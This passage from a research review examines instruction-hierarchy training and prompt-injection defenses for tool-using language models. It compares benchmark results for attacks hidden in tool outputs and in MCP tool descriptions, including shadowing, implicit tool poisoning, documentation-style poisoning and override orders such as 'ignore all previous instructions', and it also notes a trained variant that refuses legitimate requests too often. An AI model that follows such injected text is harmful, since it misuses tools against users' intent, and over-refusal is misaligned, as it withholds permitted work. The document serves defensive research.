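The internal agent test provides the best evidence that the training carries over to a new channel. Its attacks are meant to make an agent send malicious emails or take other harmful actions. Guo and colleagues compare them to an attack on a web browser with a built-in agent, described in OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025). In all four complete training examples in the IH-Challenge paper, the attack is in the user's message, yet the trained model resisted every attack in the internal test that arrived through a tool's output.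 The gain on CyberSecEval 2, an outside benchmark that also includes injections in tool outputs, was only 3 points, although the model had less room to improve. Both tests use fixed attacks. When the researchers trained an attacking model specifically against GPT-5 Mini-R, the attacker's success rate started low and then climbed.

The training also helped with unfamiliar kinds of rules. Its tasks involve simple rules such as banned words and secret PINs, but when Guo and colleagues put a written safety policy in the system message, unsafe behavior fell from 6.6% with GPT-5 Mini to 0.7% with GPT-5 Mini-R, and the trained model did not become less helpful. The model had clearly learned more than the specific rules in its tasks, but it may only have learned to follow the system message more faithfully, which is different from judging which instructions each source has the authority to give.

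### What the training costs

GPT-5 Mini-R still scored 83% on graduate-level science questions, and its score on competition mathematics rose from 93% to 94%. It did worse in ordinary conversation, where its win rate against o1, an older OpenAI model, fell from 71% to 66% and its score on a measure of user preference fell from 0.46 to 0.40. OpenAI presents these figures under the heading "No capability regressions," but the paper more accurately describes slight regressions.

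The researchers also repeated the training without the harmless requests that look forbidden. Robustness rose from 94.1% with the full dataset to 95.7%, but the model's score for answering legitimate requests fell from 95.0% to 83.1%, and its helpfulness on safety-related conversations fell from 77.3% to 61.3%. Anyone who looked only at the robustness score would have picked the model that refuses too much. These results support the claim that varied tasks can discourage a shortcut, at least when the developers know which shortcut to expect.

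### An outside check

In *IH-Benchmark*, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) of the security company HiddenLayer tested how well models follow the hierarchy. They ran 32 model configurations through 2,323 scenarios with conflicting instructions, five times each. In some scenarios, the user's instructions conflict with the system message. In the others, the user makes an ordinary request, such as for a summary of recent emails, and a tool's output contains an instruction that the user never gave.

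On average, the models followed the system message over the user 84.6% of the time, but followed the user's request over tool output only 69.6%. The table shows how much the models differ. Its last two columns break down the tool-output scenarios by what the injected instruction asked for.

| Model | System over user | User over tool output | Unauthorized tool actions resisted | Changes to response format resisted |
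|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 97.2% | 99.6% | 87.6% |
| GLM 5 | 86.3% | 71.9% | 91.8% | 38.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7% | 61.2% | 46.2% | 52.8% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4% | 5.4% | 9.3% | 1.1% |
| Average of all 32 | 84.6% | 69.6% | 77.7% | 49.8% |

For most models, the content of an injected instruction made a large difference to whether they refused it. They refused to close other customers' support tickets 94.0% of the time, but refused to switch the language of their answer only 45.9% of the time and to misreport what the tool had returned only 45.4% of the time. GLM 5 resisted most unauthorized actions but gave in to most changes of format. A model that judged instructions by their source alone would refuse these requests at similar rates, so the pattern suggests that many models respond to how dangerous a request looks as well as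 to where it came from.

Part of the gap may reflect disagreement over the rule. Under Guo and colleagues' definition, a model should follow a lower-ranked instruction if it is compatible with every higher-ranked one. If a user asks for a summary of an email and the email asks for capital letters, the two requests are compatible, so a model that applied the definition literally would write the summary in capitals. McCauley and colleagues count that as a failure because they hold that text returned by a tool has no authority to give instructions. Their rule is closer to source discipline, which depends on what a source may direct as well as on its rank. The disagreement can't explain why models misreport the tool's content, since the user wanted an accurate answer.

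Resistance also depended on how the instruction was presented. Models resisted 75.4% of instructions that were simply added to the end of the tool's content, but only 64.0% of those that came with fake boundaries, an acknowledgment of the genuine content and an explicit request to switch tasks. Grok 4.20 shifted in the opposite direction, resisting 50.6% of the first kind and 77.2% of the second. One would not expect either shift from a model with a firm rule about sources.

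A system-message warning about untrusted tool output helped some models greatly. With a detailed warning, Grok's score rose from 31.0% to 88.9%, so the model could often separate the user's request from injected text but didn't do so by default. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite started at almost the same level, 31.6%, and reached only 35.2%.

In a sample of 10,000 cases where a model resisted the injected instruction, it fully or substantially completed the user's task about 96% of the time, so high scores did not come mainly from refusing to work. Claude Opus 4.6 scored perfectly across every category and style of presentation, which shows that a model can act consistently with a source rule on a broad set of fixed attacks. But the benchmark doesn't compare models before and after hierarchy training, so it can't show how much of any score is due to that training.

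### Newer models and unfamiliar attackers

More recently, OpenAI trained an attacking model, GPT-Red, alongside a group of defending models and then used its attacks to train GPT-5.6 (*GPT‑Red*, 2026). The largest reported improvement was against a type of direct attack called "Fake Chain-of-Thought," which succeeded over 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. An early version of GPT-Red discovered this attack, and OpenAI had used such early versions to train every production model since GPT-5.3. GPT-5.6 Sol was therefore probably trained on the attack, so the result mainly shows that developers can fix a weakness once they have found it.

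GPT-5.6 Sol also handled direct attacks much better than attacks in outside material, as most models did on IH-Benchmark. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), it failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks but on 3.77% of attacks hidden in content an agent processes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), however, reports that an updated version of the model scored 100% on known attacks in connectors, which link the model to outside services. Two earlier models had scored 99.8% or higher on the same test, so the test no longer distinguished strong defenses from very strong ones.

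OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports several tests with unfamiliar attackers. In one set of jailbreak tests, half the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had kept out of training. In another, the attackers could adjust their approach over several turns, and OpenAI describes them as quite different from those used in training. GPT-6 Astra did better than earlier models against these adaptive attackers. However, jailbreak tests measure whether a model gives harmful help rather than whether it obeys the right source.

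On tests derived from GPT-Red, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.79% against prompt injection in outside material, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also had the security firm Gray Swan test the model on 1,810 attacks from the firm's attack competitions. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5%, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts are independent, this implies a success rate of at least 0.6% per attempt, about three times the 0.21% failure rate on OpenAI's own test. The two sets of attacks may differ in difficulty, but the model clearly improved on attacks that OpenAI's attacker did not write. Training may not account for the whole gain, because the version Gray Swan tested had safeguards enabled.

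System cards rarely isolate one attack style, but a smaller experiment in *ToolHazard* (2026) does. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on three styles of prompt injection and tested it on three others, including attacks spread over several turns. Both its scores were within 1.5 points of those for a model trained on all six styles. A general rule would produce this result, but it could also occur if training on the three test styles did little good. Chen and colleagues, who developed SecPO, also reserve some types of attack for testing.

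### Where the attacks were placed

None of the hierarchy training or tests described in these papers and system cards put the attack in a tool description. Wallace and colleagues trained on attacks in user messages and search results, and their tool tests put attacks in the values that tools return. The training examples in the IH-Challenge paper put attacks in the user's message, and its agent tests put them in tool outputs. The "product description" that hides an instruction in one IH-Benchmark scenario is text about an item for sale, which a tool returns after the model calls it. OpenAI gives files, web pages, emails and tool outputs as examples of places where GPT-Red can insert text, so its unpublished training may include others.

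In every test where a tool's output carries the attack, the attack ranks below the user, so under the hierarchy the model should keep to the user's request. A poisoned tool description could instead rank above the user, because Wallace and colleagues and Guo and colleagues both list the available tools among the contents of the system message, which ranks highest. The proper rank for a description written by a stranger is unsettled. If the file reader's description had the top rank, a false statement in it about `path` would restrict the allowed responses before the model considered which report the user wanted.

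The success rates from these experiments therefore can't be used as estimates for tool poisoning. Training a model to follow its system message more faithfully could even make a poisoned description more effective, although none of these experiments measured that. The experiments do give some reason to think a model could learn a better rule for descriptions, because GPT-5 Mini-R applied what it had learned to unfamiliar tasks, human attackers and apparently a new channel. The model's developers would first have to decide what a tool's provider may tell the model to do, and then train on that.

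Lateos' *GPT-5 Nano Vulnerability test results you should know before deploying* (2026) reports that GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model, strongly resisted surface-level attacks but was susceptible to poisoned MCP tool descriptions. The test used ten cases for each type of attack, too few to establish how often each type succeeds, and it doesn't show whether hierarchy training helped or hurt.

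## The view that tool descriptions need limited authority

Neither a rule to ignore untrusted text nor a ranking of sources is enough for a model to handle tool descriptions correctly. If the file reader's description says that `path` must begin at the project folder, a model that ignores this will get the call wrong. But a model that gives the whole description the same authority as the system message will also accept a stranger's false statements.

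The third view is that a tool's description should have authority only over what that tool does and how to call it. It should not direct the use of other tools or replace something the user asked for. This limit is a form of source discipline because it depends on which tool's description a sentence appears in and what it would control, regardless of wording. The statement about the project folder is legitimate in the file reader's description but out of scope in a daily quotation tool's description, even if it is true.

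The boundary is harder to draw than this suggests, because honest descriptions also refer to other tools. *Think Twice Before You Act* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to transfer $5,000 between two accounts. One tool's description says to confirm the user's identity before any financial operation, and the agent should do so. The poisoned description of a backup tool says to email the account details to an outside address before the transfer. Both descriptions add a step before another tool runs, so a ban on mentioning other tools would block the identity check as well as the attack. One solution is to let a description set rules only for tools from the same provider. A bank that supplies both the verification tool and the transfer tool could then require the identity check, but an unrelated provider of the backup tool could not set rules for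 the bank's tools.

### Neither trusted nor untrusted

Current training methods have no label for text with limited authority. SecPO's definition of the injection problem assumes that the agent already knows which inputs to trust. Chen and colleagues say that which inputs to trust is clear in most real cases, but tool descriptions are an exception. The host could mark each sentence of a description as trusted or untrusted, but someone would first have to decide which sentences deserve trust.

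DataSentinel, a program that screens text for prompt injections, shows what can go wrong when a defense treats every instruction as suspect. As Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *TRUSTDESC*, DataSentinel gives a language model a known instruction followed by the text being checked. If the model fails to carry out the known instruction, DataSentinel flags the text as containing an instruction of its own. Dai and colleagues ran it on harmless tool descriptions from three benchmarks, and it flagged 100%, 85.5% and 90.0% of them. They suggest this happened because ordinary descriptions read like instructions, as in "Execute the SQL statement." If so, DataSentinel detected real instructions but wrongly treated them as attacks.

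Five other detectors avoid this mistake, flagging at most 1.3% of the harmless descriptions on any benchmark. But a detector can also raise few false alarms because it rarely flags anything. Two of the five, both commercial scanners built for agent tools, caught at most 44% of any type of attack on any benchmark.

### How an unused tool redirects another

Shadowing tests the scope rule most directly, because the harmful text is in one tool's description but is about another tool. If the quotation tool's description makes a false statement about file locations, the model still picks the file reader when the user asks for the project report, but the false statement is in its context when it fills in `path`. The quotation tool never runs, so a log of tool calls shows only a trusted tool working normally.

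Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, tested a poisoned tool description in four host applications (Cursor, Windsurf, Cline and Claude Desktop). Their attack resembled Invariant Labs' email demonstration, using a fake addition tool whose description changed the email's recipient. They used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, except in Claude Desktop, which offered only the Claude model, and ran each combination five times. The attack succeeded in most settings in Cursor, Windsurf and Cline. Claude Desktop sometimes blocked the call with a message about its usage policy, but at other times showed the message and made the call anyway. By default, every application except Cline hid the details, so the user saw only that an email had gone out.

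Li and Gao present the five runs as proof that the attack is feasible, not as an estimate of how often it works. In their tests of ordinary tool poisoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the planted instructions as abnormal in its visible reasoning, then followed them. It had no firm rule against obeying such instructions, so noticing them did not protect it.

A larger study, *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025), measured success rates by combining poisoned tools with 353 genuine tools from 45 real servers. An attack counted as a success only if the model carried out the harmful step with a genuine tool, without calling the poisoned one. Across 20 model settings, the average success rate was 36.5%. Attacks meant to change one argument in a call the user wanted succeeded most often, at 46.7%. Attacks meant to make the model call a different tool succeeded 36.7% of the time when the user had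 asked for what the poisoned tool claimed to do, and 26.7% when the poisoned tool posed as a background process.

Models almost never refused. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, in fewer than 3% of cases. When attacks failed, it was usually because the poisoned text had no visible effect, which could mean good judgment or inattention. Inattention seems to explain some of these failures, because letting Qwen3-8b reason before acting raised the attack success rate from 14.0% to 41.8%. A model that makes more use of its tools' documentation may also follow more of the instructions an attacker has put there.

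Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-ITP*, call this implicit tool poisoning. The model never calls the poisoned tool, but the tool's description leads it to misuse a legitimate tool with greater powers. The researchers automatically generated new descriptions for 548 of the MCPTox cases and compared them with the hand-written ones on 12 model settings. The generated descriptions succeeded more often in all 12 settings, and by more than 10 percentage points in eight. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, they succeeded 84.2% of the time, compared with 48.2% for the hand-written ones. Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, so their rates may not hold for current models, but the comparison suggests that hand-written tests understate the risk.

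### Ordinary injections in an unfamiliar place

Li and colleagues also say that ordinary injections become largely ineffective when moved from a tool's output into its description, citing an experiment in *MCPTox*. The experiment placed attack texts from InjecAgent, which normally appear in tool outputs, in tool descriptions. On Qwen3-8b, these attacks succeeded 0.1% of the time with reasoning and never without it, while attacks written for descriptions succeeded 41.8% of the time with reasoning and 14.0% without it.

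Wang and colleagues suggest two reasons why injections written for tool outputs may work less well in tool descriptions. An injection in a tool's output is the latest thing the model has read, while in a description it is one entry in a long list. These injections also give a command without saying when it applies. The experiment covers only one small model. It compares the moved injections with other attacks in descriptions, not with the same injections in tool outputs, so it doesn't measure how much less effective they became. Still, a developer who tested a trained model by moving a standard set of injections into tool descriptions might find that almost none worked and credit the training, when the undefended model would have ignored them too.

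### When models do notice shadowing

The results in *Semantic Attacks on Tool-Augmented LLMs*, by Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2025), look much better. Across three models, 75% to 97% of shadowing attempts were blocked, but only 42% to 60% of attempts to poison a tool's own description were. The researchers conclude that interference between tools is easier to identify than a subtle change to one tool's description.

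That conclusion may not hold outside their setup. DeepSeek-V3 had the best shadowing score, 97%, yet in *MCPTox* 65.8% of the basic attacks that changed another tool's argument succeeded against a model of the same name. Jamshidi and colleagues used six tools of their own and single-step tasks. Their system prompt told the models to use only relevant tools and to avoid unnecessary access to sensitive data. Their attacks were vague hints, such as a suggestion to include more context about the user, whereas those in MCPTox gave explicit instructions. The harmless descriptions that the paper prints also don't mention other tools, so a model that blocked every cross-reference could have scored well, even though it would also block the bank's identity check. The results show that models can detect shadowing under favorable conditions.

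### A test for the scope rule

None of the training experiments described so far left shadowing out of training and then tested for it. Shi and colleagues tried five existing defenses against shadowing, but none was a specially trained model. One added a system prompt instruction to focus on each description's core function and ignore possible injections, which comes close to stating the scope rule. Shi and colleagues report that the defenses helped only partly and that attacks still succeeded relatively often.

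Dai and colleagues came closest to running the missing test. They used DPO to train Qwen3.8-27B on tool descriptions poisoned by their own method, then attacked the model with nine other methods. The success rate of one of these, MCP-ITP, fell from 66.7% to 26.7%. But they had rewritten MCP-ITP for this study so that it changed an argument of the poisoned tool itself. The attack no longer involved a second tool, so the result doesn't show whether the training protects against shadowing.

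A direct experiment would train a model on poisoned descriptions that misstate only their own tools' arguments. The training data would also include harmless descriptions, some of which honestly refer to other tools from the same provider, but no description that affects another provider's tool. The test would put the same sentence in different descriptions. The table gives four cases and shows how a model would respond if it had learned either of two simpler habits.

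| Test case | Correct response | A model that looks for attack wording | A model that distrusts all descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The file reader's description says `path` begins at a certain folder | Follow | Follows | Ignores |
| A stranger's quotation tool names a different folder for the file reader | Ignore | May follow | Ignores |
| A bank's verification tool calls for an identity check before the bank's transfer tool runs | Follow | Follows | Ignores |
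| A stranger's backup tool calls for its own check before the bank's transfer tool runs | Ignore | May follow | Ignores |

Only a model that keeps track of which provider is describing which tool would reliably get all four right. The researchers would need to test an undefended model to see whether the shadowing cases work at all, since training can't reduce a success rate that is already near zero. They would also need to test a model trained with shadowing examples to see how much protection is lost when training leaves them out.

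The test should use many tools, all from servers absent from training. With 200 independent cases of each kind, a measured rate of 10% would have a margin of error of about four percentage points. Five runs are far too few, because an attack that succeeds 45% of the time would still fail in all five about 5% of the time.

The model would also have to see who supplied each description. Cursor gives some indication of this by adding the server's name to each tool's name. But Li and Gao found that when two servers offered tools with the same name, Cursor always ran the one listed first, even if the model had chosen the other. A model that applied the scope rule perfectly could still end up using the attacker's tool in such a host.

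### Rewriting descriptions

Some researchers prefer not to rely on the model's judgment. Ye and colleagues discard the provider's description and generate a new one from the tool's code. Their system, TRUSTDESC, first isolates the code that the tool can reach. It then removes comments and shortens long names, since either could carry a message to the model. A language model drafts a description from what remains, and the system runs the tool on sample tasks and deletes any claim that fails these tests. Because the new description is based on only one tool's code, an attacker has no obvious way to insert a false statement about another tool.

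This also addresses a deception that the scope rule misses. A provider can exaggerate the merits of its own tool, which the rule allows it to discuss, and so draw requests away from better tools. Ye and colleagues found a real case involving two servers that look up programming documentation. The provider of one praises its results so highly, and so strongly encourages models to use it for any coding task, that a model may choose it even when the user asked for the other.

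On 208 tasks using 52 tools, the generated descriptions raised task success by an average of 4.3% over the originals. Each description took about 26 seconds to produce and cost just over one cent. But the method needs the tool's source code, and a user who connects to a remote server may have only its address. The current version handles only Python and TypeScript.

Attackers can also plant misleading names in the code. When Ye and colleagues tried this over 15 rounds, the attack succeeded between 44.7% and 67.4% of the time. That is a serious gap, although they call the system resilient because the rate did not climb steadily. A tool with an accurate description can also return misleading output. In Li and Gao's tests, false error messages from a tool misled models more often than poisoned descriptions did.

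### Separating tools from one another

Shi and colleagues' system, Tool-Guard, keeps the original descriptions but limits which ones the model reads together. Shi and colleagues call this isolated planning, although the model still reads descriptions while it plans. Tool-Guard isolates the tools from one another, and only after something looks wrong.

1. The model proposes a tool call with every description in view.
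2. Two checks, both made by a language model, examine the call before it runs. One asks whether the call is a sensible next step in the user's task. The other asks whether its arguments come from the user's request or from earlier results. Neither check sees the tool descriptions.
3. If the call fails either check, Tool-Guard moves the chosen tool into a second group. The model then plans the step twice, each time seeing only one group's descriptions.
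4. Tool-Guard takes whichever plan contains a usable call and checks it again, up to a limit of three attempts.

In the quotation example, the attacker's file location should fail the second check because it came from neither the user nor any earlier result. Tool-Guard would then move the file reader into its own group, and the model would fill in `path` again without seeing the quotation tool's description. Tool-Guard can also separate whole servers instead of single tools, so a bank's tools could still refer to one another.

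The researchers tested this on AgentDojo by poisoning about 40% of the tools in each part of the benchmark, choosing tools that the tasks rarely use. Against GPT-4o-mini, shadowing succeeded 10.3% of the time without a defense and 0.8% of the time with Tool-Guard, averaged over five runs. When the researchers repeatedly revised the attacks to get past the checks, the rate reached only 2.1%.

Most of this protection comes from the checks. In a version without the separate groups, the attack success rate stayed at 2.1%, but the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 58.8% to 26.8%. The separation lets the agent continue its work after a check stops a bad call. But the full system took about 3.7 times as long as an undefended agent, and with Gemini 2.5 Flash it completed 61.8% of tasks without an attack and 38.2% with one.

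Separating tools can't fix a tool whose own description is poisoned, because the description stays with the tool in either group. If the file reader's description contains the false statement about `path`, the checks may block the call, but the model will read the same statement when it tries again. The checks could also reject legitimate calls when a required value, such as a region code, appears only in the description, because they can't trace where the value came from.

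### Learning scope from matched examples

Both systems leave some attacks for the model to judge, so there is still a case for training. Developers could use matched examples to teach the model what a description has the authority to say, despite the objection that this boundary is too fine to learn and that a trained model will end up either trusting descriptions or avoiding them. Each pair would use the same sentence twice, once in a description with the authority to say it and once in a description without, so wording would no longer predict the right answer. Developers could produce the target response for the harmful version by deleting the sentence and recording what the model does, much as SecPO does for injected data.

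The evidence for this reply is indirect, because it comes from examples that did not involve tool descriptions. The swapped-role examples in *The Illusion of Role Separation* and the harmless requests that look forbidden in IH-Challenge both helped by pairing similar text with different correct answers, which made a shortcut unreliable.

The experiment by Dai and colleagues suggests that training without harmless descriptions can make a model worse at choosing tools. They built their training pairs from poisoned descriptions. The resulting model resisted every attack better than before, but its score for choosing tools on clean requests fell from 93.3% to 78.0%. Its MMLU score stayed at about 85%, so the training harmed tool use but not general ability, as one would expect if the model had become wary of all descriptions. Including harmless descriptions in the training data might have prevented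 this, but the researchers did not report testing it.

Matched examples also need a correct answer, and the scope rule doesn't always provide one. If the user names a file, a description that substitutes another is clearly out of scope. But if the user asks only to see "the settings," the file reader's description can legitimately supply a default location, and a dishonest provider can supply a bad one the same way. Attacks do better where users leave such gaps. Dai and colleagues' method both succeeded and escaped detection 63.8% of the time on MCPTox, where requests state exact values, but 81.5% and 93.8% of the time on two benchmarks where they don't. Knowing which tool a description belongs to doesn't resolve these cases, because a provider is allowed to set defaults for its own tool. The model would also need a rule about which defaults it can accept without asking the user.

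## Does resistance to one wording carry over to another?

Dai and colleagues ran the most direct experiments on this question in November 2026. They found that models trained to ignore inserted commands had little or no extra protection against poisoned descriptions written as documentation, but a model trained on documentation-style poisoning became much harder to fool with commands. The contrast is large, but the two experiments used different models, training data and measures of success, and one set of tests had only 16 cases.

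### Models without injection-resistant training

Besides MCPTox, two benchmarks measure how often attacks through tools succeed against undefended models. *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests ten models against 12 kinds of attack, using real tools and checking whether the attacker got the intended result. *When the Manual Lies* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduces MCP-TDP, a set of 32 cases in which a tool's description presents a harmful step as something the tool requires. It runs each case five times on eight models and inspects the files and logs for damage.

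| Benchmark and attack | Average success | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCPTox, instructions about a genuine tool | 36.5% | 5.1% | 72.8% |
| MSB, a command in a tool's description | 20.2% | 0% | 66.9% |
| MSB, an argument the tool doesn't need | 76.5% | 36.3% | 98.8% |
| MCP-TDP, a harmful step presented as a requirement | 88.2% | 72.3% | 99.7% |

The two MSB rows come from the same ten models. In the first, the description ends with an order to do something unrelated to the user's task, such as shutting down a program. In the second, the tool lists an extra argument, such as the name of the language model, and the model fills it in without being ordered to. Llama 3.3 70B never obeyed the commands but supplied the unneeded argument 98.8% of the time. Part of this gap arises because filling in an argument is easier than carrying out a separate task, and revealing a model's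 name is less harmful than shutting down a program. Still, how well a model resisted commands was a poor guide to how it handled a request built into the tool's list of arguments.

MSB also shows how much the location of a command matters. GPT-5 obeyed 48.9% of the commands in tool descriptions, but only 0.3% of those in tool outputs where the attacker posed as the user and 1.3% of those in fake error messages. GPT-4o-mini had the opposite weakness, obeying 2.6% of the commands in descriptions and 91.8% of those from a fake user. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the models had harmless tools in the description tests but not in these two output tests. GPT-5 also obeyed 30% of commands in documents it retrieved, so it wasn't uniformly resistant to commands in tool outputs.

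The MCP-TDP rates are the highest of the three. Attacks that altered a familiar tool's description succeeded 95.2% of the time, compared with 82.8% for attacks that added a new tool. Some published rates, such as 99.8%, are impossible with 160 or fewer runs per model, so the last digits are unreliable, but the models clearly complied most of the time. A filter meant to catch harmful input lowered GPT-4o's rate from 99.7% to 84.4%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 98.0% to 99.8%. Liu and colleagues suggest that the filter screens for openly malicious text and accepts a harmful step described as part of the tool's operation.

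These benchmarks tested models from 2025 or earlier, but newer models are not obviously safer. Dai and colleagues' documentation-style attack succeeded against an undefended Qwen3.8-27B, released in August 2026, in 88% to 100% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

### One attack in three wordings

Wang and colleagues ran the MCPTox attacks in three versions. One stated the malicious instruction plainly, one began with a tag marking the instruction as important, and one began with an order to ignore all previous instructions. The wording made little difference for most models. Across the 20 model settings, the tag raised the average success rate by 2.0 percentage points and the override order by 2.6.

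Claude 3.7 Sonnet was an exception. The table gives its attack success rates.

| What the attack makes the model do | Plain | Marked important | Order to ignore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call a different tool from the one the user's request needs | 25.9% | 17.3% | 47.2% |
| Take an extra step before an ordinary action | 42.2% | 9.3% | 44.5% |
| Change one argument of a call the user wanted | 47.7% | 6.4% | 53.7% |

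The attacker's goal, the poisoned tool and the user's request are the same across each row. Tagging the instruction as important cut the success rate of argument changes against Claude by 41 points, but Claude remained vulnerable when the tag was missing or replaced by an override order. No other model's rate fell by more than about ten points when the tag was added. MCPTox doesn't show what in Claude's training caused this, but a model that judged instructions by their source would not have treated the three versions so differently. Claude rarely refused openly, so it must have avoided most of the tagged attacks without objecting to them.

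Some failed attacks in MCPTox still misled the model. In 18.9% of the failures, the model called the poisoned tool instead of misusing a genuine one. Wang and colleagues count these as failures because calling the poisoned tool is less stealthy.

### From commands to documentation

Dai and colleagues' attack, GRAFT, makes the attacker's value read like ordinary documentation for the tool. The nine attacks they compare it with all add an explicit command to the original description. Three use fixed templates. Enhanced-1 tags the command as important, Enhanced-2 includes an order to ignore previous instructions, and Combined adds a fake sign that the task is already finished. Programs wrote the other six: AttackMove, MCP-ITP, and two versions each of CTH and PISmith.

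The test cases come from three benchmarks: 16 from MSB, 75 from MCPTox, and 18 from MCP-SafetyBench, in which a poisoned description tells the agent to overwrite an argument without mentioning it. In every case, the attacker wants the model to call a particular tool with a particular value for one argument.

The researchers first tried these attacks on the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta-SecAlign, which had learned to ignore commands inserted into retrieved data. GRAFT succeeded in 100% of the MSB cases against both models. In the MCP-SafetyBench cases, it succeeded 88.9% of the time against the larger model and 72.2% against the smaller one. In the MCPTox cases, it succeeded 56.0% of the time against the larger model and 59.5% against the smaller one.

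These figures count an attack only if it changes the argument and also gets past five separate detectors. The detection requirement matters most for the template attacks, which scored 0% against both trained models on every benchmark. Those zeros don't show that training worked, because the detectors flagged 96% to 100% of the template attacks, which would have kept their scores close to zero against any model. Against the undefended Qwen3.8-27B, the same templates changed the argument in 73% to 89% of cases but also scored 0% once they had to evade the detectors.

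The same requirement makes the trained models look slightly more resistant to GRAFT than they are. The detectors flagged none of GRAFT's descriptions on MSB or MCP-SafetyBench, but they flagged 18.7% on MCPTox. Without detectors, GRAFT's success rate against the larger model on MCPTox could have been as high as about 75%.

A fairer test of the training compares each trained model with the undefended Llama model it started from, on the same measure. The table does this for the 70-billion-parameter models. CTH-Luna's descriptions average 805 tokens, so the researchers also generated a version limited to about the length of GRAFT's.

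| Attack | MSB, undefended | MSB, trained | MCP-SafetyBench, undefended | MCP-SafetyBench, trained | MCPTox, undefended | MCPTox, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAFT | 100% | 100% | 83.3% | 88.9% | 62.2% | 56.0% |
| AttackMove | 50.0% | 0% | 22.2% | 55.6% | 34.7% | 16.0% |
| MCP-ITP | 75.0% | 25.0% | 11.1% | 44.4% | 6.7% | 4.0% |
| CTH-Luna | 68.8% | 68.8% | 61.1% | 88.9% | 39.5% | 35.0% |
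| CTH-Luna, shortened | 69% | 6% | 39% | 17% | 17% | 1% |

The training cut the success of the shortened CTH-Luna attack from 11 of 16 MSB cases to one. Meta-SecAlign's training data had no poisoned tool descriptions, so some resistance to commands had carried over from retrieved data to a new channel. But on the same 16 cases and in the same channel, the training made no clear difference to GRAFT, which is written as documentation. This is the best evidence in the paper that an attack's wording limits how well the training works, and that the unfamiliar channel doesn't fully explain the training's failures.

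The training didn't reduce the success of full-length CTH-Luna on MSB, though that attack also consists of commands. On MCP-SafetyBench, AttackMove, MCP-ITP and full-length CTH-Luna all succeeded more often against the trained model, each by five or six cases out of 18. This may be because the training taught the model to follow its trusted input, including tool descriptions, more closely. However, the researchers rewrote AttackMove for each model, so its text differed between the two tests. AttackMove and MCP-ITP also showed no such increase on the other benchmarks.

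Results for the smaller trained model are also less encouraging. The success rate of the shortened CTH-Luna attack fell from 69% to 25% on MSB but rose from 11% to 17% on MCP-SafetyBench and from 0% to 3% on MCPTox. The evidence that resistance to commands carries over to tool descriptions therefore comes mainly from the larger model.

### From documentation to commands

The second experiment used the Qwen3.8-27B model that Dai and colleagues trained against their own attack. The DPO training had two stages.

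1. Each example in the first stage has an ordinary user request and a tool description poisoned by GRAFT. The preferred response is a tool call with the value the user wanted, which the researchers checked against a known correct answer. The other response is the same kind of call with the attacker's value. In the case of the poisoned file reader, the model would learn to prefer a call that opens the project report over one that opens the attacker's file.
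2. The second stage adds clean descriptions. The preferred response is the correct tool call, and the other is an invalid or empty one. This is meant to stop the model from becoming so cautious that it declines ordinary requests.

A model can get Meta-SecAlign's omelette example right by ignoring anything that looks like a stray command. GRAFT's pairs contain no stray command, and both responses in a pair may call the same tool, so the model has to learn which value to put in the argument.

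The researchers then tested the model on cases that were not used in its training. These figures are attack success rates measured without detectors.

| Test | Before training | After training | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAFT | 84.4% | 37.8% | 55% |
| Combined | 82.1% | 6.7% | 92% |
| Enhanced-1 | 75.6% | 33.3% | 56% |
| Enhanced-2 | 73.3% | 13.3% | 82% |
| AttackMove | 68.9% | 28.9% | 58% |
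| MCP-ITP | 66.7% | 26.7% | 60% |
| CTH-Luna | 85% | 22.2% | 74% |
| CTH-Terra | 71.1% | 17.8% | 75% |
| PISmith-Nano | 55.6% | 0% | 100% |
| PISmith-4o | 44.4% | 0% | 100% |
| Correct tool selection, no attack | 93.3% | 78.0% | 16% |
| MMLU, general knowledge | 85.26% | 85.31% | none |

All nine unfamiliar attacks lost at least as much of their success as GRAFT, the only attack in the training data. If the model had only memorized GRAFT's style, it should have done best against GRAFT and improved little against the commands.

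GRAFT still succeeded 37.8% of the time, however. The attack program had also used the original Qwen model, not the trained one, so this rate doesn't measure what an attacker could achieve by adapting to the new defense.

### A broader rule, or fewer tool calls?

The result is consistent with training on false documentation teaching a fairly general rule, which is to take argument values from the user's request even if a tool description specifies others. A model that had learned this rule would resist both false documentation and commands, because following either would break it. Training on commands alone wouldn't necessarily teach the rule, because a model can get those examples right just by ignoring commands. On this reading, the asymmetry arises because false documentation has no obvious warning signs, so the model has to learn the more general rule to resist it.

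The model may have learned something narrower than source discipline, though. Every attack in the second experiment sits in a tool description and tries to put a chosen value into an argument. The test held out individual cases, wordings and ways of generating attacks, but kept the attacker's goal and the channel the same. A model that had learned only to copy values from the user would do well on all ten attacks, but it would also reject legitimate values from a description, such as the region code a service requires.

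Wording still seemed to matter after the training. Enhanced-1 and Enhanced-2 give the model the same command with a different opening, and before training they succeeded about equally often. After training, the version with the tag succeeded 33.3% of the time and the version with the override order 13.3%. A model following a firm rule about where values come from would have treated them alike. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed the opposite pattern on MCPTox, resisting the tag more than the override order, so models evidently differ in which wording they resist more.

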